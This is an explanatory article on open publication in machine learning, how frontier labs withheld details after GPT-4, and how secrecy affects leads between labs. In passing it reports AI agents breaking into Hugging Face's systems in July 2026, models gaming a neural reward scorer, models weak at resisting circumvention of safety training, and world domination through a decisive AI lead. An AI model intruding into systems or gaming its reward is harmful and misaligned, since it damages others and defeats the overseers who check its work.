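# Open publication in machine learning, its retreat at frontier labs, and what that does to leads

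## What a lab can publish or withhold, and what a lead is

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program adjusts itself to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Open publication in this field means releasing research results, and often the code and finished models behind them, for anyone to read and use. Researchers mostly publish through preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without peer review. For years, the research groups of large companies published this way alongside universities.

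Open publication became less common at the top of the field after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, now withhold much of what a rival would need to rebuild their best systems. It is unclear how much this helps the leading company, because withheld knowledge can still reach rivals when staff change employers or outsiders study the finished products. The answer depends on what a lab withholds and what being ahead means.

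### How a large model comes about

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) name three inputs to modern AI: computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. To make a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, engineers first choose an architecture, which sets how many adjustable numbers the model has and how it combines them. They then collect and clean a large amount of text. In the next stage, pre-training, thousands of specialised chips run the model over the text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and after each prediction the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation likelier. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights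 and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on selected examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. These later stages typically cost much less than pre-training, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they can still produce large gains in capability.

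Nearly all such models use an architecture called the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them then at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier language networks were mostly recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary of the words so far. The transformer replaces the running summary with an operation called attention. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the key of each other word to score how much that other word matters to it. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to one and mixes the values in those proportions. In "the bridge that the engineers inspected last spring has closed", the calculation for "closed" can draw directly on "bridge", eight words back.

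*Mitigating Data Scarcity for Large Language Models* (2023) traces attention to work from 2014 that added it to recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues later kept attention and removed the recurrence. Chips could then process all the words of a sentence at once, which cut training time. The model also translated better, scoring 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. That was more than two points above the previous best. A specialist can explain the idea to another in a few minutes, and because the group published it, every later lab could build on it.

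### What a lab can disclose separately

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term algorithmic insight for a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. The term covers the transformer, methods of training after the main run, and ways of running a finished model more cheaply, but not weights, raw data or chips. As algorithms improved between 2012 and 2023, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that is a year behind on algorithms would need roughly three times the compute to get the same result.

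An insight is only part of what goes into a model, however. A lab can release or hold back each of the following:

- the fact that something works, which a product demonstration is enough to establish, and which spares rivals the risk of pursuing a dead end;
- the idea, described well enough for a specialist to try it;
- the code that prepares the data and runs the training;
- the weights, with which anyone who has the hardware can run the model at once;
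- the data, or at least an account of where it came from and how the lab filtered it;
- the full training recipe, meaning the order of the steps, the quantities and the settings that make the ideas work together at scale;
- the failed attempts, with the reasons for dropping them.

DeepSeek-R1, which the same Chinese company released in January 2025, shows how a lab can publish some of these and withhold others. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. Guo and colleagues disclosed the central fact, that reinforcement learning alone can produce this behaviour. They rewarded the pre-trained V3 model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, but not for the reasoning in between. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

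They disclosed the idea in full too. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question and judges every answer against the other 15. If *r* is the reward of one answer, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then pushes the model towards the right answers. The usual method estimates how good an answer should be with a second network, often about as large as the model itself, which GRPO doesn't need. Guo and colleagues also published the settings for this stage, including the learning rate, the 32 questions per step and the 10,400 steps.

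The weights are public as well, but the recipe is public only in part. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in a register that grades models on the openness of each component, lists the weights of both the pre-trained and the finished model as available. It found no training code in the company's repository and no documentation of the pre-training data beyond its size and its two languages, Chinese and English. Guo and colleagues add that this data consisted of plain web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* awards no points for disclosure of the public datasets, the web crawler or the licensed sources, but does award points for the description of synthetic data, which is text that a model has generated. About a week after R1 came out, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started a project to rebuild the missing parts, which Hugging Face's *Open-R1*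 identifies as the training pipeline and the synthetic data.

Labs seldom publish their failures, but the R1 report is a partial exception. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) finds two abandoned attempts in it, both from early in the project, with the reason for dropping each. Guo and colleagues also explain why they avoided scoring the reasoning tasks with a neural network: in long training runs, the model tends to find ways of pleasing the scorer without solving the problem. A warning like that can save another lab months. But these disclosures are a small part of what DeepSeek must have tried. The company put the compute for V3's final training run at $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, though the hardware has other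 uses, so the difference does not measure what the failures cost.

### Open-weight and fully open models

R1 is an open-weight model, though people often call it "open source". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model also comes with its training code and enough information about the data for an outsider to rebuild it, and R1 falls well short of that. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), everyday use of "open source" covers both downloadable and fully open models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, orders releases in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API (a connection over which other programs can query a model on its owner's servers), downloadable, and fully open.

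*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) shows how much the stricter term demands. It sorts 17 components into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report and some documentation, including a description of the data. The middle class adds the code for training and testing. Only the highest class requires the datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate versions of the model. R1 may miss even the lowest class, since the OSAI Index found no datasheet for it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires code that fully specifies how the developer processed the data and ran the training. In *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, one participant argued that R1 fails this test and that the "secret sauce" is in the missing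 code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a competitor with a model's weights can run and adapt that one model immediately, without doing any research. An insight such as GRPO doesn't give the competitor a model to run right away, but the competitor can apply it to its next model and later ones if it has the compute, data and engineers.

### Lead, lag and leak time

A lead is the distance between the front developer and those behind, and it has two units. One is capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The other unit is time. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with an ECI of 151.60. In Epoch AI's table the distance to the closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, works out as follows:

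- in capability, GPT-5.4 Pro stood at 157.73, a lead of about 6 points;
- in time, Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Kimi's score (with 153.45) on 18 November 2025, a lead of about 5 months.

A lead measured in months is also the follower's lag, the time it takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates this lag as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the follower's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. By that rule, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, having matched GPT-5.4. But the best closed model at the time scored 60 on the index yaroslavvb used, against 51 for GLM-5.2, so a short lag can coexist with a wide gap in capability.

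How many capability points a month's lead represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, or two points a month. If the frontier had moved at half that speed, an 8-point lead would have been an eight-month lead. A lead that stays constant in months therefore grows in points when progress speeds up.

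All such figures are uncertain and depend on how the lead is measured. Epoch AI gives a range for each score, and the ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.4 Pro (155 to 165) overlap. The lag also varies by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The lead also depends on which models are compared. In April 2026 Google's best model scored 156.63, only about one point behind OpenAI's, so OpenAI's lead over Google was far smaller than the lead of closed models over open ones. Finally, the lead depends on which date is used for each model. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI's table gives a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, and a company may use a model internally before either.

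Leak time is the interval between a lab's discovery of an algorithmic insight and the moment its rivals have it, by any route, including their own discovery. It is close to zero for a method that the lab posts as a preprint within a week of finding it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay uniquely valuable for years. Leak time can differ from lag, because a rival may know the idea but lack the chips to use it, or may reach the same level with more compute and without knowing the idea. Secrecy can lengthen leak time, but it lengthens a lead only to the extent that missing ideas hold followers back.

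### Why the length of a lead matters

Much of the interest in leads is commercial, but some of it concerns global power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project far enough ahead of its competitors could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, notes that technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough. The blogger pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy assumes a sufficiently superior AI would put such an advantage within reach. If that assumption is right, it matters a great deal whether secrecy can extend a lead from months to years.

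The reply is that no one could get that far ahead, because rivals would learn each new idea before the leader could turn it into a lasting advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not discuss world domination, but the specialists they consulted gave this reply some support. They said an insight as compact as the attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to copy, so a lab might lose its ideas quickly but keep its recipes secret for a good while longer.

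## How preprints, open code and a shared architecture spread results

In the 1990s, the leading machine learning journal was *Machine Learning*, published by the Dutch company Kluwer. Researchers waited up to a year to see a paper in print, and a university paid $1,050 a year for unrestricted access. When Google's researchers had the transformer ready in 2017, they posted the paper and the code in the same month, and few people in the field found that unusual.

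### Where the norm came from

Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded a free alternative, the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR), in 2000. It promised authors reviews within six weeks, let them keep their copyright, and put the final version of each accepted paper online as soon as it arrived.

In October 2001, forty editorial board members of *Machine Learning*, about two-thirds of the total, made their resignation public and endorsed a new journal, JMLR. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In a letter that Jordan (2001) circulated on their behalf, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they argued that because authors received none of the subscription money, wide distribution was the return they could reasonably expect. They added that the fees cut the field off from a much larger group of potential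 contributors around the world.

Robert Holte, the editor of *Machine Learning*, disputed part of this in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation* (2001). He replied that the articles were already available electronically and that the copyright agreement let authors pass copies to students and colleagues. He also told the Boston Globe that the new journal, JMLR, had famous names on its board but no history of publishing highly cited papers. In the citation ranking for 2002, however, JMLR stood first among 74 artificial intelligence journals. Free access still cost MIT Press, which printed the paper edition, so much money that it ended the arrangement in 2004. Volunteers have always done the editorial work.

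JMLR still reviewed papers before releasing them, but preprints are available without review. An author uploads a paper to arXiv, a free server that physicists started in 1991, and anyone can read it within days. ICLR, a conference that began in 2013, also made its reviewing public. It posts submissions and reviews on the OpenReview website, so outsiders can read a paper while reviewers are still debating it.

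The strength of the norm showed in 2018, when Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription-only journal. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had resigned from the *Machine Learning* board in 2001, coordinated a petition whose signatories promised not to submit to, review for or edit the new journal. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) counted 2,160 signatures less than three days after the release. About 3,000 people had signed by mid-May, according to a *Science* report cited in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (2018). The signatories also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors.

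Dietterich's argument was partly about fairness, since many universities can't afford either kind of fee, and partly about speed, because open access lets anyone read the latest work and add to it. The publisher answered that selective journals need investment, and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. It also said that it encouraged authors to post preprints, which was a substantial concession. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article objected that some of the protesters were on leave from their universities at Amazon or Google, and that a company that keeps its researchers' results as its own property removes them from public view more thoroughly than any subscription does. In 2018 this could still sound far-fetched, because those companies were publishing freely.

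### What each step of the cycle saved

By 2017, a group with a new result typically posted a preprint and released the code, which ran on a software framework that other groups already used. The result was a score on a public benchmark, a test that everyone runs on the same data. Another group then changed one part of the system, beat the score and posted the next preprint.

Preprints let researchers read a paper before it has been reviewed and presented at a conference. Vaswani and colleagues posted the transformer paper in June 2017, six months before they presented it at a conference that December. For BERT, a Google language model from 2018, the gap was eight months. Preprints also let researchers respond to very recent work. The transformer paper compares its scores with those of ConvS2S, a translation system that Facebook researchers had posted only a month earlier. At the old pace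 of the journal *Machine Learning*, ConvS2S might not have reached print until 2018.

Released code saves researchers from having to rebuild a system from its description, an attempt that often fails. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) collects several tests of this. One researcher tried to reimplement the algorithms of 255 papers from scratch and reproduced 63.4% of them. Another group reproduced 5 of 15 papers that shared only their data, and 6 of 7 that shared data and code. These success rates do not measure how much time the code saved. Released code does not always run, either. A third team got the code to run for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that included it.

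A common framework saves engineering work. Kaiser (2017), in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*, complained that most systems of the time had their own setup, so anyone with a new idea first had to rebuild everything around it. Google released the transformer in Tensor2Tensor, a library that runs on TensorFlow, Google's free software for building neural networks. The library splits a system into standard parts, such as the dataset, the architecture and the training settings, so a researcher can test a new architecture by replacing only that part. Kaiser's team tried the library on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, which specialists had studied for decades. They added the data and adjusted the model in a few days, and within a week the transformer scored 91.3 on the standard test, against 91.7 for the best system trained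 on the same data.

With a shared benchmark, researchers can compare their system with a rival's without running the rival's. Vaswani and colleagues trained and tested on public collections of translated sentences, about 4.5 million pairs for English and German and 36 million for English and French, so they could print their scores beside eight earlier results from the literature. Reproducing those results would have taken a lot of computation. By their estimate, one of the earlier English-to-French systems, a combination of several models, had taken nearly fifty times as much computation to train as their largest transformer.

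Published comparisons can still mislead. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims rested on weak comparisons. Lee also argues that journals and conferences select for success. Researchers share their failures through mentoring and conversation but rarely in print, so even when publication was most open, it spread mostly what had worked.

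### The transformer from June 2017 to November 2018

The central idea of the transformer preprint fits on one line:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words at once, and softmax turns scores into shares. The length of a key, *d*, was 64 in the basic published model, so the program divides each score by the square root of 64, which is 8. Each score is a sum of 64 products, so if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has a variance of 64. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push softmax to an extreme at which the training signal almost vanishes. Dividing by 8 brings the variance back to 1.

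"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and gave the number of layers, the size of each and the rule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The rate rises for the first 4,000 steps, then falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. The preprint also has a table of variants, including several that did not help. Using one attention calculation instead of eight parallel ones lowered the BLEU translation score by 0.9 points, while letting the model learn its own markers for word order made almost no difference. The smaller version trained in twelve hours on one machine with eight graphics chips, and the larger one in three and a half days. None of this required data or hardware that only Google had.

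The code followed at once, and Kaiser announced it on 19 June 2017. He reported that a small transformer scored 24.9 on English-to-German translation after a day of training on a single chip, while GNMT, Google's earlier translation system, had scored 24.6 after a day on 96 chips. At the end of August, Uszkoreit (2017) wrote in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, that anyone could now train such a network with a few commands, and invited outsiders to experiment with it.

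OpenAI released the first GPT model, with a paper and code, on 11 June 2018. Its *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) describes the approach as "a combination of two existing ideas", the transformer and pre-training on unlabelled text. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues explain that raw text is abundant but examples labelled with the right answer are scarce. They therefore pre-trained the model on raw text and fine-tuned it for each task on the few labelled examples available.

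Researchers can easily reuse part of a published architecture, as Radford and colleagues did with Google's transformer. The original has an encoder that reads the whole input sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time, with a mask that hides the tokens still to come. Radford and colleagues kept only the decoder, which suits a model that predicts the next word.

Google responded in October 2018 with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which kept the encoder so the model could use the words on both sides of a gap. The paper cited OpenAI's and adopted its method of pre-training a model and then fine-tuning it. Adapting BERT to a new task required only one additional output layer. BERT scored 80.5% on GLUE, which combines several tests of language understanding into one score. The previous best was GPT's 72.8%.

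*Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced on 2 November that the code was free as well. The release included Google's pre-trained models, so users could skip the expensive part of the work. Packt Hub, a news site for programmers, repeated Google's claim that a user could build a state-of-the-art question-answering system in half an hour on one of Google's rented chips, or in a few hours on a single graphics chip.

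OpenAI's paper came a year after Google's. Google replied four months later, and the trained weights were public within another month. OpenAI went on to use the transformer for its later GPT models, Meta used it for Llama, Google for Gemini, and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3.

### What Google kept and what it gave away

The transformer's leak time was about zero, since OpenAI's researchers could read the paper on the same day as everyone else outside Google. They took a year to turn it into GPT. During that year Google had the same knowledge, more computing power and the people who had invented the design, yet it did not produce the first well-known model to combine the transformer with pre-training on raw text. Publication alone seems unlikely to explain why Google had no head start in this use of its own idea.

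In hindsight, Google gave away a lot by publishing the transformer. Rivals could test the design on one machine and, if they had many, scale it up without paying for the research behind it. Google also published the training recipe, including tuning details that competitors would otherwise have found by trial and error.

Google still benefited from the transformer after publishing it. Nearly every account of the subject credits Vaswani and colleagues. Google released both the transformer and BERT in TensorFlow, so people who wanted to use them learned Google's tools, and the quickest way to adapt BERT was on a chip that Google rents out. Google could also learn from what others did with the design. Within four months of GPT, it had adopted OpenAI's contribution and passed OpenAI's score, which would have been harder if OpenAI had not published its paper.

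The transformer preprint's account of earlier work suggests that others were close to the same design. Attention had been public since 2014. Several groups had already replaced recurrence with designs that process words in parallel, such as ConvS2S, and others had used attention within a single sentence for reading comprehension and summarising. The exact combination still mattered, and the earlier parallel designs scored noticeably lower. If Google had kept the transformer secret, a rival might have needed a year or two to put the pieces together in the same way, though that is a guess and could be wrong in either direction.

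### Sharing and growth at the conferences, 2014 to 2024

The transformer is one famous case. To see whether ordinary researchers also became more open, Coakley and colleagues examined all 56,800 main-track papers at five leading AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) from 2014 to 2024. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it links to its code, and to quote the passage supporting each answer. The team refined the questions on 400 papers that people had already labelled by hand, then labelled another 160 randomly drawn papers to check the results. The model's answers about code matched the human labels 93% of the time.

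| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at the five conferences | 1,206 | 12,026 |
| Share with open code | 13% | 69% |
| Share using open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Share with both | 11% | 64% |
| Share with neither | 29% | 4% |
| Estimated share that others could reproduce | 28% | 64% |

The percentages are shares of the empirical papers, which are 92% of the total. Papers with both code and data overtook papers with neither in about 2017. The trend line for code rose by about 4 percentage points a year up to 2018 and by nearly 6 a year from 2019.

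Coakley and colleagues did not test whether anyone could reproduce the papers. The last row comes from the small replication study described above. They assumed that 86% of papers with code and data would hold up (the 6 out of 7) and 33% of those with data alone (the 5 out of 15). For 2024 that gives

0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%,

where 27% is the share of papers with open data but no code. It is a thin foundation. With only seven papers in the sample, the true rate behind the 86% could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The rise in shared code is much better supported than the estimate of how many results would survive a second attempt.

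Even the figures for code need some caution. The model checked whether a paper mentions a link, not whether the link works or the code is complete. It also overcounted slightly: about one in nine of the papers it credited with code in the check sample had none. "Open datasets" mostly means that a group used a well-known public collection, and a company gives up nothing by doing that. But these faults are very unlikely to explain the rise from 13% to 69% unless they grew enormously over the decade.

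Conference rules seem to explain little of the change. NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019 asking authors what they had shared and documented, and the other conferences added lists or guidelines between 2021 and 2023. Coakley and colleagues compared the trends before and after these changes for seven items at each of the five conferences. The trend steepened in only 15 of the 35 cases, no more than chance would produce. The clearest exception was at NeurIPS, where authors began describing their hardware much more often. Otherwise, researchers were already adopting these practices before the rules arrived, as one would expect in a field whose senior people had been campaigning for free access since 2001.

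As publication became more open, the number of papers also grew. NeurIPS published 411 papers in 2014 and 4,035 in 2024, while ICLR went from 38 to 2,260. Submissions are climbing faster still. According to Lee, ICLR received roughly 7,000 in 2024, 12,000 in 2025 and nearly 20,000 in 2026, partly because language models make manuscripts much easier to produce. Language models are also used to write reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, though the exact figure is uncertain because detectors make mistakes. Preprints let readers see results without waiting for review, but readers now spend some of the time saved looking for the next transformer among tens of thousands of papers, with less help from careful reviewers than before.

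The share of papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since, though it remains above its 2014 level. From 2018 onwards, company papers more often than not did better than academic papers on the documentation items that Coakley and colleagues tracked. Coakley and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that companies still submit what is in effect academic research and keep the work closest to products private.

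That would reconcile the rise of sharing across the field with the retreat of its largest labs. Coakley and colleagues measure sharing per published paper, so a lab that stops submitting drops out of the count without lowering the average. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out how the company built the model, but it was not a conference paper, so it does not affect the 69%.

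## What the leading labs stopped publishing after GPT-4

OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019 and withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, but both times it explained the design well enough for a rival with enough chips to build something similar. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it no longer explained the design. Google and Meta, which had published more than almost any other company, later became more secretive too.

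### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a transformer with 1.5 billion weights that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published the paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, it explained that people might misuse the model to mass-produce misleading news, spam or messages that impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model that November. Solaiman, who worked on the release at OpenAI, later made staged release a level on her six-level scale. OpenAI did not release the training text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but the paper explained how the company had collected it.

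OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the architecture, the sources of the training text, the share of each, and the compute used for training. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI never released the weights. According to *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a review of the series, GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights, roughly 100 times as many as GPT-2, and outsiders could use it only through an API with limited access. OpenAI said it chose an API partly to earn money from the model and partly so it could cut off users who abused it. A rival who read the paper still had to pay for its own training run, but it knew what to build and roughly how much compute to buy.

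| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | published | published | "Transformer-style", no details |
| Number of weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | withheld |
| Training data | described, not released | described, not released | public and licensed data, no details |
| Weights | released in stages | withheld | withheld |

### The GPT-4 report

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI wrote that it had pre-trained GPT-4 to predict the next token and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers supply the reward. It said it would give no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

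Competition is a reason to keep details from other companies, and safety is a reason to keep them from anyone who might build something dangerous. OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which detail, so a reader can't tell whether safety alone would have led it to withhold the model's size, for example. In 2019 it had cited only misuse as its reason for withholding work. It promised to share more technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

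The GPT-4 Technical Report still contains a lot of information. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from another company. OpenAI admitted that it had accidentally included parts of one collection of tests in the training data, and it left those results out. It also released the code for its testing framework and attached a long document on the model's risks.

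For a rival, the most informative part is probably the section on scaling. OpenAI could not afford to tune a model of this size by trial and error, so it wanted to know the result of the run in advance. It trained small models by the same methods, with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, *C* is the training compute, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent *b* is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. If *b* were −0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the removable part. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the main run began, and GPT-4's final loss matched it closely. OpenAI also used a similar curve to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems.

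The graphs in the GPT-4 Technical Report plot performance against training compute, but they give compute only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1. A reader can compare GPT-4 with a model that used a ten-thousandth as much compute but can't find out how much either of them used. OpenAI credited the accuracy of its performance forecasts to infrastructure and optimisation methods that it had developed for the purpose but did not describe. Rivals learned that such forecasts are possible, which is useful to know before paying for a huge training run, but they had to find the method themselves.

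Outsiders tried to calculate the missing details. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a survey from the same month, includes an estimate that GPT-4 was trained on about 28 trillion tokens, based on the scaling graph and an older published scaling law. That is twenty times the largest dataset reported until then. An estimate that high probably means that one of the assumptions was wrong, but nobody outside OpenAI could check which one.

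### Google's delays and Meta's change of course

Google tightened its publication rules at about the same time. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products, the *Washington Post* reported that May. Google's report on its language model PaLM 2, also released that May, did not give the model's size. A year earlier, Google had disclosed that the first PaLM had 540 billion weights.

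The rules became more formal after Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on the lab's restrictions, citing seven of its current and former researchers. According to a summary of that report by the Egyptian news site El Balad, the lab had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required several people to approve any publication. Three former researchers said the lab had become especially reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Some researchers left because scientists build their careers on publications, and one said that being unable to publish ends a research career.

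The newspaper did not name its sources for any of this, and "strategic" could cover a few papers a year or most of them. The embargo delays papers rather than blocking them, but a six-month delay would have erased the whole head start that the transformer preprint gave outsiders. It is also longer than the average lag that Epoch AI has measured for the best open-weight models since January 2026.

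Meta, by contrast, let outsiders download the weights of its best models for about three years, starting with Llama 2 in July 2023. It described Llama 2 and Llama 3 in long technical reports. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), by the researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, notes that Meta released no such report for Llama 4, its flagship of April 2025. On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model it had built under Alexandr Wang (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark*). It did not release the weights of Muse Spark, although it has since released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

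### Who approves outside evaluators' reports

Until 2026 the labs' decisions about publication mostly concerned their own staff, but that autumn a dispute began over what outsiders could publish after working inside a lab. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days and spoke of "editorial independence".

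On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks told the agency the labs feared evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One of them described possible safeguards under which lab employees would watch the evaluators work and nobody could be embedded at one lab while working at another. A contract that Reuters saw already bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

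Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they have a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

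Evaluators need some of the information that labs want to keep secret in order to judge how dangerous a model is. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, ran into this problem when they investigated the July 2026 break-in to Hugging Face's systems by AI agents running on OpenAI's models. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

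OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They acknowledged that their decisions about the text were also influenced by a worry that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. A lab can therefore affect what an evaluator writes without having a veto. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. The accord that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in late September lists independent evaluation among its measures but does not specify how the reviews should work.

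### What the labs still publish

The labs still publish safety research and system cards, which report how a lab tested a new model's abilities and risks and which safeguards it added. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and posted the results, including unflattering ones about their own models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes behaved in worrying ways, especially when a user tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker at resisting attempts to get around their safety training.

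Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, is another area where the labs publish. In 2024 Anthropic described a method for finding millions of recognisable concepts inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but it did not disclose the model's weights or size. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for papers on safety and reliability than any of the major American academic institutions in the comparison. Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI in general have more citations than those of the top four academic institutions combined. But citations only measure how much other researchers use published papers, so a lab could withhold nine in ten of its findings and still score well.

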